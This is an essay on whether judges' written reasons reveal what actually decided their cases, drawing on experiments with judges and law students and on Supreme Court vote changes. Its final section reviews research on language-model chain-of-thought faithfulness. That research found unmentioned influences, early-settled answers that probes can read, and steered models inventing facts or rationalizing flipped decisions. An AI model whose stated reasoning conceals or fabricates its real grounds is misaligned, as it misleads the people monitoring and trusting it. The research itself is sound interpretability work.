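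How a verdict is reached may still be good evidence about the reasons for it, as Bankowski's example of the jury shows. He argues that the way we look for the truth partly determines the truth we get. Rules of evidence determine what jurors hear, and jurors then build the most coherent story they can from it. Juries in common-law countries usually announce a verdict without giving reasons, so there is no opinion to test. An appeals court can ask whether the evidence was enough for a reasonable jury to convict, but it mostly can't say whether the jurors believed the right witness. A chemist can ignore the hat because she can test the vaccine again, but no one can rerun the testimony, so people have to judge the verdict by checking whether the jurors heard both sides and whether anyone had bribed them.

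## Do judges' written reasons leave out what moved them?

Hutcheson thought judges decided hard cases by a trained feeling, while Segal and Spaeth thought Supreme Court justices decided cases by their policy preferences. Both views predict that something a judge leaves out of the opinion helps produce the decision. If this happens often, the reasons in an opinion are a poor guide to why one side won.

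Real cases rarely show clearly what moved a judge. If a court frees a polite defendant and convicts a rude one, the difference may be due to the evidence in each case. An experimenter can give many judges the same case, randomly assigning them to versions that differ in one detail. If the verdicts differ between versions by more than chance would explain, the detail influenced some of them, and the experimenter can check whether the judges' reasons mention it.

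### One appeal, two defendants

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, ran this kind of test on US federal judges. They adapted a real appeal from the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The original defendant, Momčilo Perišić, Yugoslavia's highest-ranking general for much of the Bosnian War, had organized weapons and personnel for a Bosnian Serb army that he knew was committing war crimes. The legal question was whether giving substantial help to people who commit a crime is enough to "aid and abet" it, or whether the help must be specifically directed at the crime.

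The judges had 55 minutes with the agreed facts, a brief from each side, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one precedent. Then they upheld or reversed the conviction and wrote a short explanation.

Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied the defendant and the precedent. Posner and Saran (2026), who later gave the same case to language models, describe both variations in *Judge AI*. For some judges, the defendant was Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war. For others, he was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent was either *Šainović*, which held that help need not be specifically directed at a crime and so favored conviction, or *Vasiljević*, which defined aiding and abetting as specifically directed help and so favored acquittal.

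Law professors who answered a survey expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. In fact the precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percentage points. The gap is somewhat smaller in the data on 31 judges that Posner and Saran reanalyze. Their percentages imply these counts of judges who upheld the conviction:

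| | Precedent favors conviction | Precedent favors acquittal | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (likeable) | 4 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Vuković (not likeable) | 7 of 7 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 15 (93%) |

None of the judges' explanations mentioned or hinted at sympathy for the defendant, but 61 percent cited the precedent, 34 percent the statute and 16 percent some point of policy. One judge who upheld Horvat's conviction called the *Šainović* ruling "heavily researched, well-reasoned, and deeply analyzed". As a group, then, the judges wrote about the precedent, which had no measurable effect on their verdicts, and left out sympathy, which had a large effect, much as Frank would have predicted.

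The counts also show that the result is fragile. Nearly all of the gap comes from the judges who read the precedent favoring conviction, six of whom overturned Horvat's conviction. Among those who read the precedent favoring acquittal, the defendant's identity made almost no difference. Judges also upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favored acquittal than when it favored conviction. No theory of judging predicts that, and Posner and Saran suspect that it resulted from the small sample.

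Three judges also reversed the conviction while writing reasons that supported upholding it. They may have ticked the wrong box. The data include only eight reversals, so a few such mistakes could substantially change the size of the gap.

Another objection is that the defendant's attitude may have been legally relevant. Posner and Saran note that a judge could take remorse as a sign that Horvat never had a guilty state of mind. This would matter more if the judges had needed to work out what he knew, but the parties had agreed on the key facts, including his knowledge, and disputed only what the law required. Remorse can properly affect sentencing, but it is hard to see how regret after a war could change the legal definition of aiding and abetting. The two defendants also differ in nationality, so the experiment can't show whether judges responded to the remorse, the reconciliation work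 or the fact that one was a Serb.

### Students followed the precedent

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared the 31 judges with 91 students at elite American law schools who decided the same case. They describe the two groups' results as "diametrically opposed". In Posner and Saran's reanalysis, students were about 32 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent they were given favored acquittal. Switching the defendant changed the rate at which they upheld it by about one point.

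The judges' result is harder to attribute to the materials, because students with much less legal experience could find the precedent, understand it and act on it in the time available. Yet 63 percent of the students cited the precedent in their reasons, almost exactly the same share as among the judges. Someone reading only the written reasons could not have told from those figures that the precedent had influenced the students but not the judges.

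The reason the groups differed is less clear. Law schools reward students for applying the authority in front of them, while judges have spent years watching lawyers find ways around inconvenient authorities. Judges may also have learned to trust their own sense of who deserves to win, as Hutcheson did. But the students didn't just apply authority mechanically, since 63 percent of them discussed policy. Spamann and Klöhn conclude that students can't stand in for judges in experiments about legal reasoning.

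### How strong was the precedent?

The judges had some reason to give the precedent little weight. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, explain that both decisions were suggestive rather than decisive. The court in *Vasiljević* gave its definition in passing and didn't need it to decide the case. *Šainović* concerned an officer in the same organization as the killers, whereas Horvat and Vuković had helped a separate army. A judge who took precedent seriously could therefore have declined to follow either decision. The weak precedent in the American experiment had no visible effect, but a strong one might have.

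Liu and colleagues tested a strong precedent in a study of 48 judges from Zhejiang province in China. Ten of the judges read the tribunal's actual ruling in favor of Perišić, with the names and some of the facts changed, and it matched the case they were deciding almost exactly. Only four of those ten upheld the conviction, compared with 32 of the 38 judges who had a weaker precedent.

China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite most earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and only 14 of the 48 mentioned the precedent. When Liu and colleagues excluded those 14, the effect on verdicts was basically unchanged. So the remaining judges did not mention a consideration that lawyers in many countries would regard as an excellent legal reason, which shows that an omission from an opinion need not conceal a prejudice.

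This result could also be a fluke, because the crucial group had only ten judges. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave the same case to 299 judges in seven countries, including China and the United States. Some received a precedent strongly favoring the defendant, but the study reported no effect of precedent.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) used a more ordinary case than a war-crimes appeal. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to damages from a car accident. Beatrice Parker was badly hurt while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. A court had already valued her pain and suffering, and her lost enjoyment of life, at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap.

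The answer depended on the state where the judge was sitting. Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) sets out the design. Wyoming had a rule, that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota had a standard, which leaves more to judgment: a court should apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Precedent and the leading restatement of the law indicated that this meant the state where Parker and Rodgers both lived. Klerman and Spamann switched the two locations around, which gave four versions of the legal problem:

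| Judge sits in | Accident in | Both live in | Law that should apply | Rodgers owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | $250,000 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | $250,000 |

They also made either Parker or Rodgers the more sympathetic of the two, using details such as working as a paramedic, dealing drugs or caring for a sick aunt.

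The judges chose the designated law 52 percent of the time, and their sympathies had no detectable effect. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did.

Random guessing would have picked the designated law about half the time, but the judges weren't necessarily guessing, because following a consistent rule could give the same result. A judge who always awarded full compensation would match the table in two of its four rows. So would a judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident, because she would be right every time in Wyoming and wrong every time in South Dakota.

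There are signs of each. In *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023), a summary for specialists, Spamann and Klerman report some bias toward the plaintiff under both the rule and the standard, and that judges who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to decide by the place of the accident. An earlier version of the study (Klerman and Spamann 2021) noted that many judges chose full compensation even when the law seemed to require the cap.

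A judge may well dislike cutting a badly injured woman's award by two-thirds, but Wyoming's rule gives the judge no way to turn that dislike into a legal reason, because only the place of the accident matters. A judge who wants Parker to get the full amount after an accident in Kansas has to defy the rule openly or find another argument for Nebraska law. Georgia's courts did something similar when they called reckless driving an assault to reach a heavier sentence. But the evidence about the cap is weaker than the evidence about Horvat and Vuković, because Klerman and Spamann never varied the cap. Every judge chose between $250,000 and $750,000, so we don't know what they would have done if both states had allowed the same award.

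Some of the supposed errors may not be errors. "Most significant relationship" is vague enough for a judge to argue honestly that an accident in Kansas has most to do with Kansas, even if most lawyers would look to the couple's home state. Posner and Saran make this point, and add that the experiment doesn't compare only a rule with a standard, because the two states' doctrines also point to different states' law. The vagueness excuses some of the South Dakota verdicts, but Wyoming's rule didn't leave judges room for that argument.

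Sympathy had no effect here, which is also awkward for the realists. Either judges respond to it only in some kinds of case, or the difference between Horvat and Vuković was partly due to chance. Other experiments suggest that sympathy does sometimes affect judges. In Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie's *Heart Versus Head* (2015), for example, judges were more willing to cancel a credit-card debt if the debtor had spent the money on caring for a sick relative than if it had gone on a spring-break trip.

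### Fast answers

These experiments compare verdicts with reasons, but they don't show whether the verdict came first. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) came closer to studying the hunch in *Blinking on the Bench*. They propose that judges usually begin with an intuitive answer and sometimes override it by deliberating. Hutcheson described roughly the same sequence, but with a weaker check at the end.

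Their simplest evidence is a test of three short puzzles that the psychologist Shane Frederick devised. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Of 252 Florida trial judges who answered all three puzzles, 175 said ten cents and 71 said five.

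The judges averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three, slightly below a group of Harvard students and slightly above a much larger group at Michigan. About 31 percent got none right and 15 percent got all three. Judges who gave the intuitive wrong answer to the bat puzzle estimated, on average, that 91 percent of their colleagues would get it right, while those who solved it estimated 65 percent. A wrong intuition apparently made the problem look easy, which suggests that judges may not notice when they need to check a hunch.

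Puzzles about bats differ from lawsuits, and judges at a conference had little reason to work hard on them, so Guthrie and colleagues also report results from legal problems. In one, judges set damages for a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm after a delivery truck hit him. Judges who learned only that he wanted a significant payment awarded $808,000 on average. Those who learned that his lawyer had demanded $10 million at a failed settlement conference awarded an average of $2.21 million. The median rose less, from $700,000 to $1 million, so a few very large awards account for much of the difference in averages.

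A low number, by contrast, reduced awards. When the defendant asked for dismissal, arguing that the claim was worth less than the $75,000 minimum for a federal court, nearly all the judges rejected the request as baseless. But they awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1.249 million from judges who hadn't seen the request. The $75,000 minimum has no bearing on the value of an arm, and a judge explaining an award would be unlikely to cite it. This is probably the best evidence in the article that judges can be moved by something they wouldn't put in an opinion, although Guthrie and colleagues studied the awards, not written reasons.

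A problem about a falling barrel tested how judges handle statistics. The barrel had injured a passer-by outside a warehouse where workers secured 1 barrel in 1,000 negligently. Negligently secured barrels fell 90 percent of the time and properly secured ones 1 percent. Out of 100,000 barrels, 100 are negligently secured and 90 of those fall, while 999 of the other 99,900 also fall. Negligence therefore explains 90 of 1,089 falls, or about 8 percent. Roughly 40 percent of the judges chose the correct range, but about as many thought negligence was more than 75 percent likely. Still, the judges did much better than doctors, fewer than 20 percent of whom solved a similar medical problem.

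The judges did best on a problem about a police search. An officer thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. Some judges had to decide whether to issue a warrant to search the trunk. Others learned that he had already searched it and found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon, and had to decide whether to admit the evidence. The two groups found probable cause at similar rates, even though knowing that the officer was right would be expected to make his suspicion look more reasonable. The rate was 24 percent among judges who didn't know the result and 28 percent among those who did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

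Guthrie and colleagues suggest that judges distrusted their first impressions because the law on searches is intricate. If they are right, legal rules can block an outside influence before it reaches the verdict, which the drastic versions of realism rule out. The explanation is plausible but untested. They compare this problem with one in which judges had to guess how an appeals court had ruled, and knowing the ruling strongly affected their guesses. The two problems differ in subject and in whether the judges were ruling or predicting, so something other than the intricacy of the law may explain the different results.

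### An hour alone with the papers

These judges all had an hour or less, with no clerk to research the law and no colleagues to object to a draft. The verdicts were imaginary, and nobody could appeal. A federal appeals court would have given the war-crimes case to a panel, and a judge who let Horvat go because he seemed decent might have had to defend the result to two colleagues who weren't persuaded. Spamann and Klöhn may therefore have measured a first reaction that the ordinary process would often have corrected.

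On the other hand, trial judges decide many things alone and quickly, and they see and hear the people involved. Reading a paragraph about a defendant's remorse is a weak substitute for watching him on the stand, so judges might feel more sympathy in a real courtroom than in the laboratory.

The unfamiliar law also makes the experiment a poor test of the hunch as Hutcheson understood it. His hunch depended on long experience with similar cases, and most of these judges had never seen one. Liu and colleagues explain that the experimenters chose an international case partly so that judges wouldn't already know the answer, which makes the experiment a fair test of a new precedent.

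The written reasons were also short. The American judges averaged 93 words in the war-crimes case, so they could have left out a lot without trying to hide it. Still, most of them mentioned the precedent. Holste and Spamann (2023) describe a broader gap in the evidence in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*. They call the effect of law in the few direct experiments "puzzlingly weak", but warn that studies of irrelevant influences can't take the place of studies of law. Law and irrelevant influences could both affect verdicts, and much of the variation between judges remains unexplained.

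### Cause without a culprit

If the 37-point gap in Posner and Saran's data is accurate, the choice of defendant would change the verdict of at least 37 in every 100 such judges. As many as 63 might have decided the same way for either defendant, and their written reasons might be entirely accurate. Each judge saw only one defendant, so we can't tell which judges were swayed. Guthrie and colleagues make the same point about damages. The groups differ, but some judges who heard the $10 million demand seem to have resisted it.

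Even if Horvat's character swayed a judge, its absence from her written reasons doesn't prove that she rationalized in the strict sense, deciding to free him first and looking for an argument afterwards. She might instead have found the defense brief slightly more convincing because she liked him, and reached her verdict through its argument. She could then sincerely deny that his character had anything to do with it. The experiment would record the same verdict and the same omission in both cases.

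Wasserstrom's question of whether the verdict is justified has to be answered separately. In February 2013 the real tribunal's appeals judges reversed Perišić's conviction because he hadn't specifically directed his help at the crimes. Eleven months later, in *Šainović*, they held that the law didn't require specific direction. Competent judges with plenty of time had defended both readings of the law, so a judge could write a respectable opinion for either verdict, whatever he or she felt about the defendant.

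But the two defendants had done the same thing, and the same law applied to both. If aiding and abetting requires specific direction, Vuković should be acquitted too, and if it doesn't, Horvat's conviction should stand. The only rule that would separate them is one that acquits people who regret a war and convicts people who mock the court. No judge proposed that rule, and it would fail Wasserstrom's test, since a general's later behavior doesn't change how much his weapons helped the people who committed the crimes. Each opinion could therefore pass on its own even though nothing justified the difference between the two groups. A lawyer could not discover this by checking the reasoning of a single opinion, however carefully.

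In the other experiments, whether the law supports a verdict is a separate question from whether the opinion discloses what moved the judge. A Wyoming judge who applies Nebraska law to a Kansas accident has misapplied the rule, and a lawyer can see that without knowing whether she pitied Parker. A Chinese judge who follows a strong precedent without mentioning it may have reached a verdict that the law fully supports, but left the best argument for it out of the opinion.

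## Does having to write reasons change the verdict?

Wasserstrom's answer to the realists depends on a claim he barely documented, that judges sometimes drop a verdict because they can't find good enough reasons for it. If this happens often, a judge may get her verdict from a hunch, but she keeps it only if she can justify it in writing. Discovery and justification would then be linked in practice, as some of Wasserstrom's critics thought, even though they remain different questions. If it hardly ever happens, Hutcheson was right to call the opinion an apologia.

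### "It just won't write"

Appellate judges say an opinion "won't write" when the verdict falls apart during drafting. Patricia Wald (1995), who joined the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in 1979 and later led it, says in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* that it is "not so unusual" for a judge to change the rationale or even the result midway for this reason. By then, the judges on the panel have read the briefs, heard the lawyers and agreed on a result. Wald thinks the true test comes when one of them has to reason it out in writing, knowing that she will answer for the logic and for its effect on later cases.

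"Not so unusual" is too vague to give a frequency, and a judge who changes only her rationale keeps her verdict. But at least one change of result is well documented. In *Lee v. Weisman* (1992), the Supreme Court justices voted five to four in private to allow prayers at public school graduations, and Justice Anthony Kennedy took on writing the majority opinion. He later told Justice Harry Blackmun, in a note that became public with Blackmun's papers, that after he had written it "my draft looked quite wrong". He rewrote it to forbid the prayers, and his change of vote reversed the result. In the published opinion, he applied a test he had favored in an earlier case, whether the school had pressured students into taking part. So he seems to have kept his rule and changed his mind about what it required, which a person could easily discover by trying to apply it on paper. His note is still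 a judge's report about himself, but unlike Hutcheson's confession, it is supported by an actual change of vote.

Richard Posner, who had been a federal appeals judge for thirty years, also thinks writing can change a judge's mind. In *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts* (2013), he calls writing "a process of discovery" because searching for words gives the writer new ideas. He wants judges to write their own opinions for this reason, but he believes most now edit drafts by their law clerks, who are usually recent graduates.

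The rest of Posner's testimony is less encouraging. A clerk who finds a problem while drafting may hide it rather than admit having missed it before the judges voted. Clerks tend to think their job is to write a brief for the side the judge has picked, and judges, who used to be advocates, tend to see the opinion the same way. A judge who has announced even a tentative vote may stick to it to save face. Alex Kozinski, another appeals judge, claimed that clerks keep judges honest by challenging bad reasons. Posner doubts that many clerks dare to, and notes that Kozinski has fired some of his. He also advises judges to put the result at the end of the opinion, because a result on the first page makes everything after it look like rationalization. He admits that this is a matter of rhetoric, since the judge will have settled on an outcome, at least tentatively, before writing.

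Most appeals never get the test of a full written opinion. Wald reports that in the year to September 1994, federal appeals courts decided about 74 percent of their cases on the merits without a published opinion. The parties got a short statement, usually written by a clerk, within hours or days. A bar committee applied the written criteria of Wald's own court and questioned 40 percent of the decisions not to publish, though these were supposed to be the easy cases, where a first judgment least needs checking. Wald had seen judges agree on an unpublished result to avoid a long debate about what law controlled the case, and would-be dissenters accept a result they disliked as long as it set no precedent.

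### Votes that changed

Supreme Court justices vote at a private conference after hearing a case. One of them then drafts an opinion, and the others can switch sides until the Court announces its decision. Several justices kept records of the conference votes, which scholars have compared with the final votes to estimate how often justices switched.

J. Woodford Howard (1968) argued in *On the Fluidity of Judicial Choice*, from a small number of important cases, that nearly every major decision of the 1940s underwent significant changes in votes and language before it reached the public. Saul Brenner, another political scientist, then counted votes on the Court under Chief Justice Fred Vinson, from 1946 to 1953. As Segal and Spaeth summarize his findings, justices' first and final votes matched in 86 percent of instances. In 8.6 percent of cases, changed votes turned the losing side into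 the winning one.

These figures look small, but Epstein and Knight (1995), in *Documenting Strategic Interaction on the U.S. Supreme Court*, point out that at least one justice changed his vote in 61 percent of Brenner's cases. The two statistics are compatible, since each case has up to nine votes that could move. Epstein and Knight then used the papers of Brennan and Marshall to study the Court under Warren Burger. They took 157 cases from the term that began in 1983 and 125 important cases from 1969 to 1985:

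| | 1983 term | Important cases |
|---|---|---|
| At least one vote changed | about 50% | nearly 70% |
| Average vote changes per case | 0.95 | about 1.3 |
| Outcome changed | 9.6% | 21.4% |
| Major change in the opinion's policy or rationale | 45% | 62% |

With nine justices voting, those averages mean that about 11 percent of votes changed in the ordinary cases and 14 percent in the important ones, which is close to Brenner's figure. But Epstein and Knight also count it as a change when a justice took no position at conference and voted later, so some of these changes are just late decisions.

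Segal and Spaeth had used Brenner's numbers to argue that vote switching was too rare to matter much. But Epstein and Knight note that by 1995 Spaeth was writing that justices "not uncommonly" change their votes after conference, and that this sometimes changes who wins.

### Why justices switch

A switched vote is evidence for Wasserstrom only if the justice found the reasons for her first vote inadequate, and many switches have a simpler explanation, which is that the justice went along with the majority. Barry Cushman, in *Inside the Taft Court*, studied the surviving conference records of the 1920s for 117 major cases and found that by far the most common change was for a justice who had dissented or passed at conference to join the majority. Cushman (2016) found the same pattern in *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court*, which covers 62 major decisions of the mid-1930s, and attributes it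 to a norm that justices who lost at conference should accept the result. Brenner, Caporale and Winter (1996) likewise report in *Fluidity and Coalition Sizes on the Supreme Court* that switching tends to enlarge majorities and make decisions unanimous.

The habit partly outlasted the norm. In 1984 Blackmun told Rehnquist that he would give him a "graveyard dissent", a disagreement that a justice leaves unpublished, and go along. A justice who does this may still think his own arguments were right. He also can't change who wins, since he is joining the side that is already ahead. The share of cases whose outcome changed is therefore more informative here than the share of votes that changed.

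Bargaining can also change outcomes. In more than half of Epstein and Knight's cases, at least one justice tried to bargain with the opinion's author, in notes such as "I will join your opinion if you will make one change in it". Maltzman and Wahlbeck (1996), in *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court*, compared several explanations for why justices switched votes. They concluded that justices switched mainly to get a policy closer to the one they wanted, and only in limited instances because they had been unsure about the issues or felt institutional pressure.

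Kennedy's vote in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) may be an example. A state court had ordered a new trial because it found that a fellow prisoner, a paid FBI informant, had coerced a confession. Kennedy didn't think the confession was coerced, so he should have voted to reverse, but he voted to uphold the order. Parameswaran and Cameron interpret this as a strategic vote that let him influence the Court's answer to the broader question of whether a conviction can ever survive the use of a coerced confession. Kennedy's published explanation was that he accepted his colleagues' finding of coercion to give the state court a clear mandate. On either account, he still thought the confession wasn't coerced, so this vote differs from the one in the graduation case. A table of votes that went against a justice's own view would still list both.

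Bargaining among judges can also make an opinion misrepresent its author's thinking, whether or not she decided by hunch. Wald explains that an author with two possible rationales will use the one that can win a majority, even if she prefers the other. The stated reasons may then be ones that enough judges could sign but none preferred.

Nobody has counted how many changed outcomes resemble the graduation case, but one recent finding suggests there may not be many among the closest votes. Clark, Montagnes and Spenkuch (2022), in *Politics from the Bench?*, found that ideology predicts a justice's vote even better than usual when that vote decides the case. Those are also the cases where a draft has the best chance of changing the result, because only one justice has to switch.

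### What a low rate of change can mean

Suppose judges changed only four verdicts in a hundred while writing their reasons. A follower of Hutcheson would say that they decide by hunch and can nearly always justify the result. The rate could also be low because their first judgment already took account of the law, leaving little to correct.

In 70 of every 100 cases before the imaginary court described earlier, the judges can write an opinion justifying only one verdict. If they know the law well, their first judgment may be right in 66 of those 70, and drafting corrects the other four. In a second imaginary court, the judges always favor the more likeable party at first, and are ingenious enough to write an opinion for that party in 96 of every 100 cases. Having to write reasons changes four verdicts in each court, although legal reasons largely determine the verdicts in the first and barely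 affect them in the second.

A study of vote changes would miss precedent's influence on justices who followed it from the start. In 1923 the Supreme Court struck down a minimum wage for women in *Adkins v. Children's Hospital*. Cushman found that by 1925 five of the sitting justices thought the decision was wrong, and that it survived only because four of them followed it as precedent anyway. A justice who votes this way at conference and again at the end shows no change, even though precedent caused the vote. Precedent also had more influence here than Spaeth and Segal found among dissenters, though this example covers one precedent and a handful of justices.

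There are two other reasons not to read too much into the rate. By the time the justices vote at conference, they have read the briefs and heard the argument, so the vote isn't a first hunch, and any of them may already have changed their minds. The Supreme Court also mostly takes cases in which respectable lawyers disagree, so verdicts that judges can't justify in writing should be rarer there than on Wald's court. Testing the effect of writing requires giving judges the same case and having only some of them write reasons.

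### Writing first, writing later

Zhuang Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, ran such an experiment on serving Chinese judges, each of whom took part in only one condition. Liu used a stimulus that gave judges negative feelings toward a defendant. Some judges had to write down their reasons before deciding, while others went straight to the decision. The stimulus had significantly less effect on the judges who wrote first. This is direct evidence that writing can weaken the influence of a factor that judges would leave out of their opinions, though it doesn't show that writing eliminates that influence.

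In his second experiment, Liu made judges deliberate for a set period, and this reduced the bias in a similar way. Perhaps writing reasons helped only because it slowed the judges down, and not because it showed them that an argument failed.

The order of writing and deciding also matters. Liu's judges wrote before they decided, whereas an appellate judge normally votes and then writes. His results are therefore a better argument for changing court practice than for trusting it. In later experiments, reported in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) again found that irrelevant factors could influence Chinese judges, who could use a range of legal techniques to rationalize the biased result. A judge already committed to a verdict can use her legal training to defend it as easily as to test it. Researchers can impose either order on a language model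 by telling it to reason first or to answer first.

Writing reasons may also change verdicts when no one is biased. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, studied whether giving reasons affects the inclination to depart from formal legal rules. According to the research summary *judicial decision making* from Bar-Ilan University, judges who justified their decisions in writing kept closer to legal norms and relied less on their sense of equity.

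This is good if the judge's sense of equity is mostly sympathy for whoever seems nicer, but less clearly good if the rule is harsh. A tenant might lose her home because she filed a form one day late. The judge may feel that this is wrong, try to explain why, and find that the deadline takes one sentence to cite while the exception takes five pages and might not survive an appeal. If the judge then rules for the landlord, writing has changed the verdict, but only because one side was easier to write. Wasserstrom would want to know whether a strict deadline does more good than one with exceptions, and the difficulty of drafting is poor evidence about that. Hutcheson would probably have told the judge to stay with the hunch.

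In a third experiment, Liu studied judges who leave the writing to someone else, as many American judges do with their clerks. Delegating the reasons reinforced the judges' bias. A court in Shenzhen has since adopted a similar division of labor. The judge makes an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text (Liu and Li, 2025, *How do judges use large language models?*). Liu and Li expect this pattern to last. The judge can still catch a bad argument while revising, but she no longer has to write the reasoning herself, as Kennedy was doing when he found that his draft looked wrong.

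## Is a language model's answer settled before it reasons?

Researchers can interrupt a language model's reasoning after any sentence and make it answer, which nobody could do to Justice Kennedy as he drafted his opinion on graduation prayers. They can also rewrite the reasoning so far, read the numbers inside the model, and run the same case again as often as they like. This lets them turn the old positions on judging into predictions and test them.

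If Hutcheson's account fits models, the answer is already fixed when the written reasoning begins, and the chain of thought only supports it. If Segal and Spaeth's account fits, a model has stable leanings, and we can predict its verdicts better from those leanings than from the authority it cites. Wasserstrom's position implies that a reader can assess a model's reasons no matter when the answer was fixed or what the model's leanings are.

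Hutcheson's hunch came only after he had read everything and brooded. A model also processes the whole prompt before it writes a word, but its chain of thought could correspond to either the brooding or the opinion, and Hutcheson's prediction for the model depends on which. It is therefore useful to measure when the answer settles. If it settles halfway through, the first half of the chain of thought is more like brooding and the second half more like an opinion.

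### Cutting, altering and probing

Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that when the right answer to every sample question in a prompt was (A), models chose (A) more often, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. Like the experiment with Horvat and Vuković, this study revealed an influence that the stated reasons left out, but it couldn't show when the answer was fixed. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered models' reasoning, for example by adding mistakes, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*. The models relied heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. The models in both studies are long out of date, but researchers still use three methods that grew out of this kind of work.

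The simplest test is to cut the reasoning short. A researcher stops the model after its second sentence, adds something like "Therefore, the final answer is", and records what comes next, then repeats this after each later sentence. Because a model may give the right answer at one point and then lose it, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as settled only if it stays the same at every later point. Forcing an answer is also an intervention. A judge who has to vote at lunchtime will name a winner even if she would have changed her mind by evening, and a model may likewise give an answer that further reasoning would have changed.

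Another method is to alter a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes a strict version in which the researcher replaces a statement with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant. But a model that already has the right answer may ignore a planted mistake. This is sensible, even though it makes the written reasoning a poor record of how the model got its answer.

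The third method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train the probe on many questions, then test it on new ones. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses that information. Similarly, a clerk might predict a judge's vote from her face during argument, even though her face doesn't cause the vote. So researchers also steer the model, changing its activations directly to see whether the answer changes.

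### Answers that a probe can read in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer at the last moment before reasoning starts, the colon after "Let's think step by step". They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four kinds of two-way question. Their probe is just a subtraction:

w = (average activations before "yes" answers) − (average activations before "no" answers)

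The more closely the activations on a new question point in the direction of w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The score below, AUC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Question | Probe's score, range over five models | Gemma 2 9B, correct without and with written reasoning |
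|---|---|---|
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 90% and 89% |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 87% and 88% |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 78% and 89% |
| Does this conclusion follow logically? | 0.688–0.878 | 65% and 90% |

Gemma 2 9B needed to write out its reasoning on logical deduction tasks, and the answer was hard to predict in advance with the probes, presumably because the models often hadn't worked it out yet. Writing out the reasoning didn't help Gemma on social behavior tasks, where the probes could predict the answer almost perfectly before the first word.

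Cox and colleagues then added multiples of w to the activations while a model wrote, to push it away from a correct answer. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. Sometimes the model invented facts to support the new answer. When they pushed one model toward "yes" on a sentence about Lionel Messi, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. The judge who told Frank that he had licked the plaintiff "on the facts" knowingly did something similar. In other cases the model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

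Cox and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, which weakens their evidence a little. The steering may have partly affected those last words directly, without changing anything the model had settled beforehand. They also tried one reasoning model, which is trained to deliberate at length before it answers, and had little success steering it. But Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did steer reasoning models in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They studied whether a model would call an outside tool, a decision they could sometimes read before any reasoning appeared. Steering flipped the decision in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model often rationalized the new decision in its chain of thought.

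A language model can reach an answer without written reasoning and still change it when given bad reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the whole chain of thought with dots, the answer changed in at most 20 percent of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. This behavior matches only half of what Hutcheson described, because his judge was supposed to follow his hunch wherever it led.

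A language model can settle on an answer early and keep it through its reasoning. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and long reasoning hardly improved its results. In one run, its reasoning covered the weather and the effort and briefly mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash, but did not pursue that possibility. Jo calls this kind of reasoning advocacy.

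Nine of the ten correct answers came from runs with long reasoning, so deliberation occasionally helped. Jo could read the model's internal state just before the recommendation in six of those ten runs, and in five of the six it still looked like "walk". If those readings are right, the model overruled its hunch very late. But six runs is a small sample, and how well the reading tool worked depended on how Jo worded the question.

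### Easy questions and hard ones

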